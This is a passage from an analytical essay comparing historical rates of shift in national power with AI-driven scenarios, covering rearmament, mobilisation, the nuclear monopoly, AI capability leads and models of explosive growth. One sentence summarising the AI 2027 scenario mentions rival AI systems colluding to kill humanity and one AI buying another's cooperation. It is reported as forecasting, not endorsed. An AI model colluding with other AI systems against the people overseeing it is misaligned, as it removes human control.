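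Mandle's printed slopes are hard to use because the tenfold error in China's CINC slope, described in the previous section, also appears in the other share measures, and because he rounds most slopes to a single digit. The table therefore shows the slopes beside the changes implied by his first and last values.

| Measure | Germany: printed slope | Germany: points a year from endpoints | China: printed slope | China: points a year from endpoints |
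|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 0.01 | 0.15 (11.4 → 15.8) | 0.05 | 0.55 (15.4 → 23.1, 2002–2016) |
| Naval tonnage | 0.02 | 0.28 (5.7 → 13.7) | 0.02 | 0.24 (4.8 → 9.5, 2000–2020) |
| Material Military Power | 0.01 | 0.24 (5.7 → 12.6) | 0.01 | 0.10 (5.5 → 7.6, 2000–2022) |

In his abstract, Mandle describes China as rising faster than Germany on every measure, but in his results section he finds nearly identical rates except on CINC, where China rose faster. The endpoints suggest that China rose much faster on CINC, Germany rose more than twice as fast on Material Military Power, and the two were close on naval tonnage. Rounding hides Germany's advantage, because its 0.24 points a year and China's 0.10 both appear as 0.01.

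China's rise has been faster than Germany's in latent power (population and industry) but slower in existing force (weapons). This makes it hard to defend a general claim that China is rising faster than Germany did.

The fourth measure, military spending per soldier, rose by about $13,200 a year in the United States and about $2,600 a year in China, with no significant trend in Germany or Britain. The German and British figures stay low until 1914 and then jump, but part of the jump may come from a change of currency in the underlying data, which are in pounds before 1914 and in dollars after it. Mandle prints the 1914 figures as pounds.

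Britain's CINC share fell by 0.27 points a year, about twice as fast as America's has, but its share of naval tonnage rose slightly, from 29.9% to 31.8%. America's share of tonnage fell from 44.6% to 40.8% between 2010 and 2020. Britain was losing its industrial position while paying to keep its naval one, so it would have appeared to be in decline by a measure of industry but not by a measure of ships.

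### How dates and prices change China's rate

*The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (Beckley 2025) compares China's GDP with America's in dollars. The result depends heavily on the years chosen.

| Years | China's GDP as a percentage of America's | Growth differential, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 12 → 41 | 12.3 |
| 2010–2020 | 41 → 70 | 5.3 |
| 2020–2024 | 70 → 64 | −2.2 |
| 2000–2024 | 12 → 64 | 7.0 |

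In 2010, a forecaster could have projected parity within about seven years, but one using only the last four years would conclude that China was falling behind. The year 2020 is also a poor point to divide the series, because the pandemic shrank the American economy that year while China's still grew.

The 12.3% differential is far above anything in the historical table, mainly because it is calculated in current dollars. By that measure, China's economy grows relative to America's when China produces more, but also when Chinese prices rise faster than American ones or the yuan gains value. The measure can also miss real growth. Between 1978 and 1990 China's economy grew much faster than America's, but in dollars it stayed at about 6% of the American level because the government repeatedly devalued the yuan.

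The same effect may explain the recent decline. Prices fell in China while they rose in America, which lowers the ratio in dollars even if Chinese factories produce more. On official figures, China's real growth from 2020 to 2024 was nearly two points a year higher than America's. Many economists think those figures are too high, so the difference may be smaller, but the ratio still rises instead of falling when it is measured in constant prices.

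Chase-Dunn and Zhai recommend exchange rates for judging the economic weight a country can use abroad, and purchasing power for judging what a state can mobilise at home. China's economy passed the European Union's in 2010 by purchasing power and in 2018 at exchange rates.

New research can shift estimates of historical dates by even more. Maddison's older estimates show the American and British economies almost level in 1870, but Chase-Dunn and Zhai, using the 2023 edition of the data, put the year the American economy overtook the British at 1850.

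### Is the age of rising powers over?

Beckley argues that no country is now rising fast enough to overturn the global balance of power. He attributes the rise of new powers to the Industrial Revolution, which let wealth, population and military strength grow together. He counts five new great powers between 1850 and 1949, and only China since. The conditions that produced them have faded. Productivity growth is slow, populations are ageing, and conquest costs more and yields less. He thinks China is already peaking and India lacks the skilled workers and state capacity to rise as China did.

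Rhodium Group reaches a similar conclusion about China, seeing virtually no chance that it will overtake the United States as the largest economy.

Population is the easiest part of the argument to express as an annual rate. Beckley expects China's working-age population to shrink by 24.5% over the next 25 years while America's grows by 3.7%. This would slow China's growth relative to America's by about 1.3 percentage points a year, which is serious but much less than the 4.7% a year by which China outgrew America between 1978 and 2003. China would keep gaining if its output per worker grew more than 1.3 points a year faster than America's. The argument therefore depends mainly on productivity, which is harder to forecast than the number of workers.

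In an interview with Tufts Now (2026), Beckley defines a rising power as a country whose economy and military are advancing much faster than the global average, and which is rapidly catching up with any countries ahead of it. He gives no number for "much faster", but a reasonable threshold is the 3% a year at which Germany gained on Britain in manufacturing and on CINC. If any country gained on the United States at that rate for ten years, in both purchasing-power GDP and a measure of military strength, his claim would be wrong. China, starting from 64% of American GDP, would reach parity in about 15 years at that rate.

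Some of Beckley's own evidence points the other way. He reports that Russia and China have quintupled their military spending relative to the United States and its allies since 2000. That ratio grew by more than 6% a year for about 25 years, faster than every shift in the first table except the Soviet Union's. Beckley interprets this as stagnating states turning to force, as Germany and Japan did in the Depression. He may be right about the motive, but a state that arms quickly while its economy slows is still gaining military power.

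Relative power could also shift quickly without rising powers, because states can fall. On Beckley's figures, Japan's GDP dropped from 22% of the American level in 2020 to 14% in 2024, a fall of 11% a year, which is faster than any rise in the first table. Most of this drop reflects a weaker yen rather than a comparable loss of industrial capacity. But if dollar GDP is a good enough measure to show that China is slipping, it also shows American power growing very quickly relative to Japan's.

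Beckley's argument is most open to challenge on AI. He mentions forecasts that AI will raise global output by 30% a year, but sides with economists who expect about one extra percentage point of growth. His reasons are that the worst labour shortages are in physical and social work, that economies take decades to reorganise around new tools, and that about 80% of firms using generative AI reported no material effect on profits in a survey. The survey covers early use of a fast-changing technology, so it is weak evidence about the next 25 years. The point about reorganisation is stronger, because it would apply even to very capable AI.

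If China alone gained that extra percentage point of growth, the gain would offset most of the drag from its shrinking workforce. Beckley concedes that technology often surprises forecasters. He reports that after the United States restricted exports of AI chips in 2022, the US share of the world's AI computing power rose by nearly half while China's halved, leaving the United States with five times as much as China. The ratio between them tripled in about three years, a differential of more than 35% a year.

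## Checking the fastest shifts on record

Military power has sometimes shifted even faster than the balance of AI computing has since 2022. Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, write that great power transitions over the past five centuries have taken "decades, not years". The five cases below seem to be the strongest evidence against that claim.

| Case | Cause | How long the shift took | How long the advantage lasted | What ended it |
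|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament, 1933–39 | Mobilising latent power | About 5 years | Until 1941 in arms production | Germany's enemies mobilised too |
| Fall of France, 1940 | Defeat | 6 weeks | About 4 years | Soviet resistance, American mobilisation and the liberation of France |
| American mobilisation, 1940–45 | Mobilising latent power | About 2 years | Until demobilisation in troops; through the 1950s in manufacturing | American demobilisation, then recovery in Europe and Japan |
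| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | New weapon | One test, after 3.5 years of work | 4 years and 6 weeks | The first Soviet test |
| Soviet collapse, 1989–91 | State collapse | About 2 years | 16 years or more | China's growth and Russia's return to using force |

These cases were chosen for their speed, so they can show that fast shifts happen but not how often. Four of the five also come from the Second World War, the run-up to it or its aftermath, so they are not independent of one another.

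A simple formula separates the causes:

> military power = national income × share of income spent on the armed forces × force gained per unit of spending

The growth rate of military power is the sum of the growth rates of three factors, which are national income, the share of it spent on the armed forces, and the force that a given amount of spending buys. Economic growth raises national income, usually slowly. Mobilisation raises the share spent on the armed forces, and a new weapon raises the force bought. Defeat and state collapse remove a large part of national income at once, and defeat may hand it to the enemy.

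The military share of national income can rise very quickly. In *The economics of World War II*, Harrison (1998) calculates each major power's largest two-year shift of national income from civilian to military uses. The Soviet Union shifted 44% between 1940 and 1942, the United States about 31% between 1941 and 1943, and Italy, the slowest, 15% between 1939 and 1941.

### Germany and the United States mobilise

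Germany armed quickly in part because it started from almost nothing. Moorhouse's *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament* puts German arms spending at 1% of GDP in 1933 and 20% in 1938. Chambon, who studied the German air force's suppliers, cites a similar increase, by a factor of 22.

Britain responded late. Its defence spending rose from 2.8% of GDP in the financial year 1934–35 to 7.7% in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. The share of GDP spent on defence grew by about 60% a year in Germany and about 25% in Britain, a gap of 35% a year before counting any difference in economic growth.

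That figure depends heavily on the starting point. Other estimates put Germany's military spending in 1933 nearer 3% of GDP, which would cut its growth to 38% a year and the differential to 13%. When a country starts with hardly any military spending, an error of two percentage points of GDP in the starting estimate can account for most of the apparent speed.

Arms production allows a more reliable comparison. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reproduces estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, a former head of planning at the US War Production Board, who valued every country's munitions at 1944 American prices.

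| Munitions output, $ billion a year | 1935–39 average | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Britain | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |

Before the war Germany produced as much weaponry as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States combined. Unemployment stayed above 4% until 1938, and many of the workers and factories that went into rearmament had been idle, so rearming took less from the rest of the economy. Germany's lead lasted about five years, and by 1941 Britain alone was producing slightly more. Harrison explains that Germany had bought weapons for immediate campaigns, while its opponents, who could not choose when to fight, had also built factories for a long war.

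The American shift was faster still. The calculation against Germany runs as follows:

1. In 1940 the United States produced $1.5 billion of munitions and Germany $6 billion, a ratio of 0.25.
2. In 1942 the figures were $20 billion and $8.5 billion, a ratio of 2.35.
3. The logarithm of 2.35/0.25 is 2.24.
4. Dividing by two years gives a growth differential of 112% a year.

Because this is a continuous rate, the ratio roughly tripled each year. At an ordinary differential of 3%, the same shift would have taken 75 years.

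Economic growth contributed little to this. By Harrison's figures, American GDP rose from $943 billion in 1940 to $1,499 billion in 1944, measured in 1990 prices, and the share spent on the war rose from 2% to 45%, so war spending rose about 36-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the larger economy accounts for 13% of that increase and the larger share for 87%. CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War* gives a higher figure for growth, 72% between 1940 and 1945, which would raise the economy's contribution to only about 15%.

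The US Navy grew from 790 active ships in 1941 to 6,768 in 1945, and from 380,000 personnel to more than 3.4 million, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Tonnage is a better guide than the number of ships, because a landing craft and a battleship each count as one ship. Mandle puts the US share of the world's warship tonnage at 61.3% in 1945 and 71.8% in 1949. The share rose even though Congress was demanding rapid demobilisation after the war, probably because other countries' fleets shrank faster than the American one.

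Mobilisation is limited because a government cannot spend more than its entire national income on war, and in practice it has to stop well short of that. How much mobilisation can produce also depends on the size of the economy. Japan raised the military share of its national income from 22% in 1939 to 76% in 1944 but still produced only a seventh as many munitions as the United States.

The American advantage lasted longer in some areas than in others. The lead in troops shrank within a year or two of victory because American voters wanted their soldiers home. According to Mandle, the lead in manufacturing lasted through the 1950s, until western Europe and Japan recovered. The United States still had about two-fifths of the world's warship tonnage in 2020.

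### Defeat and collapse

Germany attacked France on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. On Harrison's figures, Britain and France had a combined GDP of $486 billion in 1939, which was 86% of the $562 billion for Germany, Austria and Italy. By 1941 Britain was alone, and its GDP of $344 billion was 48% of the $715 billion its enemies had with the French economy added to their own. These totals leave out the colonial empires. No difference in peacetime growth rates could have changed the balance this much in two years, and most of the change happened in the six weeks between the attack and the armistice.

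But adding all of France's output to Germany's side exaggerates the German gain. French GDP fell by about a third between 1939 and 1941, and Germany extracted only 30–40% of what remained. If we count only the part that Germany took, Britain's ratio in 1941 was about 55%. Poorer conquests yielded even less. Hitler had expected the occupied Soviet territories to feed Germany, but France supplied as much food as all of them together.

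The size of the shift also depends on which countries are counted on each side. Italy entered the war only in June 1940, and leaving it out of the 1939 total raises the starting ratio for Britain and France from 86% to 118%. Harrison's comparison shows a much smaller movement, from 2.4 to 1 in the Allies' favour in 1938 to 2 to 1 in 1941, because he counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies throughout. That grouping is sensible for explaining who won, but it doesn't reflect Britain's position in July 1940, when neither country was fighting Germany.

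Germany could draw on the French economy for about four years. By 1944, with the United States fully mobilised and the Soviet economy recovering from invasion, the Allies' combined GDP was 3.1 times that of the Axis. The Allies landed in France that summer and took it back.

The Soviet Union lost power without losing a war to its rival. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Russia kept about three-quarters of Soviet territory but only half the population. On Maddison's estimates, Soviet GDP was about 34% of America's in 1990, and Russia's alone was about 20%. The break-up therefore shrank the economy Moscow governed by two-fifths relative to America's. In the slump that followed, Russia's GDP fell further, to about 9% of America's by 1998.

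GDP does not measure the part of Soviet power that survived. Russia inherited the nuclear arsenal, including a secure second-strike capability, so it remained safe from conquest while its economy shrank.

The United States had gained this position largely through its rival's failure. Lynch and Hoffman describe it as standing alone from 1992 to 2008, when Russia invaded Georgia and the financial crisis persuaded Chinese leaders that there had to be an alternative to American dominance. Open rivalry came later, in 2014 and 2015, when Russia annexed Crimea and China asserted itself in the South China Sea. If the advantage ended then, it lasted more than 20 years. The collapse that created it took two years, while the Chinese growth that did much to erode it took decades.

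### A monopoly that won few concessions

The American nuclear monopoly began with the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, and ended with the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. The growth differential cannot describe such a shift, because the Soviet Union started with no nuclear weapons and no growth rate leads from zero to parity. The useful measurements are how many weapons the leader had and how long its rival took to build one.

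The United States had very few nuclear weapons for most of its nuclear monopoly. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) gives higher numbers, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949. Both counts at least double between 1948 and 1949, so the arsenal became large just as the monopoly was ending.

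American officials tried to turn the monopoly into bargaining power, with little success. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes how Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov answered with jokes of his own and made clear that the threat would win no concessions. Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* summarises the argument of the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko that Stalin's policy, if anything, hardened after Hiroshima. The Communists conquered most of China while the United States was still the only nuclear power.

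One reason is that the threat was hard to believe. The Soviet army already occupied eastern Europe, and few people expected the United States to start an atomic war over how Poland was governed, especially with only a dozen bombs. Soon after the war, Wolfers doubted in *The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations* that American possession of the bomb was directly connected to the difficulties between the two countries.

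The monopoly may still have been valuable for defence. Warren and Siracusa (2021) write in *The End of the U.S. Nuclear Monopoly* that all Western strategies against a possible Soviet attack relied on it. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have ordered attacks if the Americans had not had the bomb. The record of 1945–49 therefore shows that the bomb was bad at forcing a rival to give something up, but provides little evidence about how well it discouraged a rival from taking more.

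American leaders also misjudged how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948, 11 months before the first Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the probable one.

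Many forecasters kept predicting "five years" as the years went by, often without agreeing on whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Groves had good reasons for his pessimism about Soviet industry. He knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and the shortage did slow the Soviet project. But he did not allow for how much Stalin would take from a poor population to build the bomb, or for what Soviet spies had learned from the American project.

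### Did economic growth ever do this alone?

None of the five shifts came from economic growth alone. This fits with *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), which calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". It cites *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), which attributes most large, rapid shifts in power to military investment.

In their own figures for the 1930s, German GDP rose from 31% of the American level in 1929 to 43% in 1938, and Japanese GDP rose from 15% in 1929 to 23% in 1940. Germany and Japan thus gained on the United States by 3.6% and 3.9% a year, which is within the ordinary range, and the Depression in the United States accounts for part of both gains. Germany's economy was gaining at a normal pace while its military spending soared.

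Two of the five cases include faster economic shifts. American GDP grew about 8.5% a year relative to Germany's between 1940 and 1944, and Russia's fell about 10% a year relative to America's between 1990 and 1998. War orders drove the American gain by putting idle factories and unemployed people back to work, which could happen only once. Russia's slump followed the break-up of the Soviet state and its planned economy. Calling either shift economic growth would stretch the term. If they were counted, Monteiro and Debs's claim would have to be weakened to say that fast economic shifts are rare outside war and collapse.

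### The corrected baseline

Economic growth has taken decades to shift relative power. Mobilisation, defeat, state collapse and new weapons have shifted it within months or a few years. The first step of the argument about AI is that the balance between great powers moved over decades, which is true of their economies but not of their armed forces.

Lynch and Hoffman's claim holds in a narrower form. They are writing about transitions, in which one leading power replaces another, and none of the fast shifts produced a transition without slow growth beforehand. Germany's early lead in weapons did not make it the leading power, because its enemies had more resources to mobilise. The United States overtook every other power in two years, but it had been the largest economy among the great powers for decades, and mobilisation turned that long growth into military force.

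The baseline for an AI scenario should therefore be past shifts in the same kind of power. A forecast that one country's economy will outgrow another's by 30% a year is far outside the peacetime range of 1% to 5%. A forecast that a country will double its military strength relative to a rival in two years, however, has faster historical precedents.

An AI-driven shift would most resemble the arrival of a new weapon. One side would have the invention first, the rival would start its own programme, and both governments would have to guess how long the lead would last. Guessing would probably be harder than it was in the 1940s. As Gordin points out, the Americans were then watching one adversary and one technology whose details they already knew, and most of them were still wrong. A country with an AI lead might also have to mobilise, by building data centres or taking over private ones, and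 that part of the shift would look more like 1940–42.

AI differs from all five cases mainly in that it could act on every factor in the formula at once. It could make weapons more effective, help a government redirect resources to its armed forces, and raise national income. These gains could also continue, while mobilisation stops when a government runs out of income to redirect, and a conquest adds to the total only once. AI that speeds up AI research could widen its owners' lead in AI, whereas an atomic bomb did not help its owners design a better one.

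AI could also be easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Soviet spies stole details of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. A rival that stole a trained AI model and already had enough chips to run it might close much of the gap within days.

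## Turning AI scenarios into rates of power change

Forecasters predict when new AI capabilities will arrive far more often than they predict how fast one country would gain on another. Turning those dates into a rate requires knowing how large a country's AI lead is and how fast it is changing. Fast AI progress does not guarantee a shift in power between countries. In the best-known fast scenario, China stays close behind the United States until AI takes over both.

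The most extreme forecast is that one country gains a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined this in 2014 as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a threshold rather than a rate, and the definition does not quantify it. The threshold must be high, because in 1946 the United States had the world's largest economy and the only nuclear weapons, yet won few concessions from Stalin.

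### What the scenarios forecast

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI was plausible by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. If AI improved fast enough, he thought a lead of only months might be decisive.

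Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. His comparison rests on a simple multiplication:

> lead in military technology = AI lead × speed-up in research

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two to three years becomes equivalent to 20 to 30 years. A three-month lead becomes equivalent to two and a half years, which is a much weaker basis for expecting dominance. This calculation also treats a lead in research as a lead in equipment, whereas the coalition's lead in the 1991 Gulf War was in weapons its troops already had and knew how to use. Technology was also not the only reason the coalition won, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and a far smaller economy than its enemies.

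*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed scenario. A fictional American company automates coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by December. China steals one of the company's models early in the year, and by August the Chinese project is two months behind. American AI then speeds up research on algorithms 25-fold, and Chinese AI tenfold. The American project was at tenfold in June, so its two-month lead is worth somewhere between 20 and 50 months of research at the ordinary pace.

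The scenario forecasts a less dramatic change in national power. During 2028 both countries build robot factories very quickly, and by 2029 both have so many new weapons that they agree to stop. In one ending, the two countries' AI systems collude and then kill humanity. In the other, the stronger American AI gets the Chinese one to cooperate by offering it resources in deep space. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, says China stays nearly level with the US after the theft. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do think that a leading country would gain a decisive advantage by default. In their story, the main obstacle to this is poor computer security at an American company.

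They have moved their dates several times:

- In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later.
- In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they put it at about 75%.
- In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
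- In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an organisation that tests what AI models can do.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In July the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

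The revisions concern capability. An earlier date for automated research brings the arms build-up forward only if the gap between the two stays the same, and much of that gap depends on how long it takes to build factories. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress itself, such as a shortage of computing, from those that slow AI's effect on the economy, such as factory construction time. We can learn little about the second kind from new evidence about the first.

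MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, show most clearly how they derive their capability forecast:

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort grows about 25-fold, because models become roughly ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing available to run them grows 2.5-fold.
2. AI research effort will probably match human effort within 20 years, and could do so within ten.
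3. A century of progress in the decade after that would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. The requirement is so large because discoveries get harder to make and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.
4. Slow experiments and scarce equipment might raise the requirement to 10,000-fold.
5. Even in their conservative case, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade.

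They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The last step has enough margin to hold even if the growth rates are far off. But they forecast average progress across all fields, so many advances in mathematics would count towards the century of progress even if those advances did little to strengthen a navy.

Their forecast also covers the whole world, so it doesn't imply any difference in growth between countries. If relative power shifted ten times as fast too, Germany's gain on Britain of about 3% a year would become about 30%. That would require steel production and military training to speed up tenfold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people and institutions to lag behind the technology.

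| Scenario | Forecast about AI capability | Forecast about national power |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI plausible by 2027, superintelligence by 2030 | A lead of one to three years could be decisive |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Arms build-up in 2028–29, with China close behind the United States |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025 | AI matches human research effort within 20 years, then a century of progress in a decade | No rate; authoritarian countries might industrialise faster |

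### From months of lead to a ratio

Researchers usually give an AI lead in months. Converting it into a ratio requires knowing how fast capability grows. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Let D be the number of months in which the leader's capability doubles, and L the lead in months. A follower that is L months behind has the capability that the leader had L months ago. The leader has doubled its capability L/D times since then, so:

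> capability ratio = 2^(L/D)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) put the doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can do at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Three months is 0.83 doublings, so the leading model can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower can. If the leader succeeds at 27-hour tasks half the time, the follower succeeds equally often at tasks of about 15 hours.

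Epoch AI, a research group, found a larger gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which covers models with downloadable weights in general. The midpoint of 6.5 months gives a ratio of about 3.5, with a range from 3.2 at six months to 3.8 at seven.

The estimate of the leader's advantage is sensitive to the assumed doubling time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) combines a lag of 4.4 months with a doubling time of 5.5 months to get a ratio of 1.74. A doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the ratio by a third, to 2.3, with the same lag and the same models.

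Both ratios above also combine numbers from different tests. Raschka measured the lag on an index of benchmark scores, while the doubling time comes from the length of mostly software tasks. A model could be three months behind on one and five months behind on the other. The cybersecurity ratio needs a doubling time for cybersecurity tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that every benchmark is a product of its era, so even a consistent set of tests can mislead over long periods.

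A ratio is still not a rate of change. The next table turns several possible trends into growth differentials.

| Trend | Ratio now | Ratio in a year | Leader's growth differential, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead stays at 3 months | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Lead grows from 3 months to 6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 58 |
| Leader doubles every 3.6 months, follower every 7 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 112 |
| Leader doubles every 5.5 months, follower every 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | −62 |

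In the first row, both sides' capability grows at a continuous rate of 231% a year, so neither gains on the other. The third row assumes that the follower's capability keeps doubling about every seven months, the rate researchers measured in early 2025. The differential in that row happens to equal the rate at which American arms production gained on Germany's between 1940 and 1942.

The last row uses Mozilla's estimates for closed and open models, which imply that the follower overtakes the leader in about 11 months. That extrapolation probably goes too far, because followers gain partly by copying and have nothing left to copy once they catch up. But the estimates make it hard to assume that the leader is pulling away.

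### Why a ratio of 1.8 is not a ratio of power

The comparison reflects the gap between open and closed models more than the gap between countries. Raschka found that the best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, almost twice as far behind as the best Chinese one. American companies keep their best models closed, so a comparison of open models mostly reflects business strategy and doesn't show that the United States trails China in AI.

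Doubling the length of task that a model can complete also doesn't double its usefulness. An AI that can do 15-hour tasks may be nearly as useful to a tax office as one that can do 27-hour tasks. For designing a submarine, the difference could matter a great deal or not at all. The EA Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how many times better. Task length at least has a natural unit, hours, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace software engineers.

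The formula accounts for the quality of a country's models but not for how many copies it can run, and a country with five times its rival's computing power can run many more. The formula also leaves out the fact that both sides can use a model with downloadable weights. If the best model in the world were an open Chinese one, the American army could run it the next day.

Finally, AI is only one ingredient of national power. Suppose power is proportional to AI capability raised to some exponent, and the two countries are otherwise equal. With an exponent of 0.1, a capability ratio of 1.8 gives a power ratio of 1.06, and a ratio of 3.5 gives 1.13. With an exponent of 0.5, the same capability ratios give power ratios of 1.3 and 1.9. Nobody has measured this exponent. It is probably small today and would grow gradually as armies and companies came to rely on AI.

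### Unreleased models and faster research

Public comparisons cover only the models that companies have released, and the leading companies have stronger ones in-house. The hidden part of the lead can be added as follows:

> true lead = public lead + months the leader is hiding − months the follower is hiding

If the leader's private models are three months ahead of its public ones and the follower's are one month ahead, a public lead of three months is a true lead of five, and the ratio is 2.6. If the leader's private models are only one month ahead and the follower's are five, the same public lead means the apparent leader is a month behind. Analysts often correct for secrecy only on the American side, perhaps because they know more about American companies, and this can only make the American lead look larger.

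Unreleased models could also affect the doubling time, since companies use them to do AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR had unusually wide access, but outsiders cannot check the estimate well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

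The effect on national leads depends on who else speeds up. If only one country's companies accelerate, their lead in months grows. If everyone accelerates and the lead stays at three months, the ratio still rises and the trailing country falls further behind, because each month contains more progress. The ratio would be 3.2 with a doubling time of 1.8 months, and 8 with a doubling time of one month.

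Researchers disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious and breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks recent progress shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain because researchers also need computing power for experiments. He argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strictest views of that bottleneck, but that a shortage of computing power might still limit progress later.

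### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the leading AI country could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. His main argument has three premises:

1. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can turn output into more workers by building them. More workers produce more output, so growth speeds up as the economy expands.
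2. If growth depends on a country's own output, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one.
3. Growth continues to accelerate until output doubles every couple of years or faster.

The conclusion is that even a modest initial lead would eventually leave one country with more than 99% of world output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, which means many would reject the first premise.

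He illustrates the argument with this equation, where Y0 is a country's output at the start and k is a constant:

> Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

The equation describes an economy whose growth rate is always k times its current output. Take two closed economies, A with output of 1.0 and B with output of 0.8, and set k at 0.02. A initially grows at 2% a year and B at 1.6%. At year 45, A's output is 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. B's is 0.8/(1 − 0.72), or about 2.86, so A's output is 3.5 times B's.

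| Year | A's output | B's output | A/B | A's growth differential, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 2.22 | 2.25 | 5.6 |
| 45 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 49 | 50 | 3.70 | 13.5 | 93 |

If both economies instead grew exponentially at 2% a year, the ratio would still be 1.25 at year 49.

For the first 39 years, A's differential is no higher than the 1% to 5% typical of past great powers, so anyone watching would think this an ordinary case of uneven growth. They would also get little warning from the average rate at which A gains on B, which is 2.3% a year over the first 45 years and 34% a year over the next four.

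B follows the same path as A, 12.5 years later. A reaches an output of 2.0 at year 25, and B reaches it at year 37.5. The lag stays constant, but A's doubling time shrinks from 25 years for the first doubling to 12.5 for the second and 6.25 for the third. As with the AI leads discussed earlier, but on a larger scale, a constant lead in time becomes an ever larger ratio when growth accelerates.

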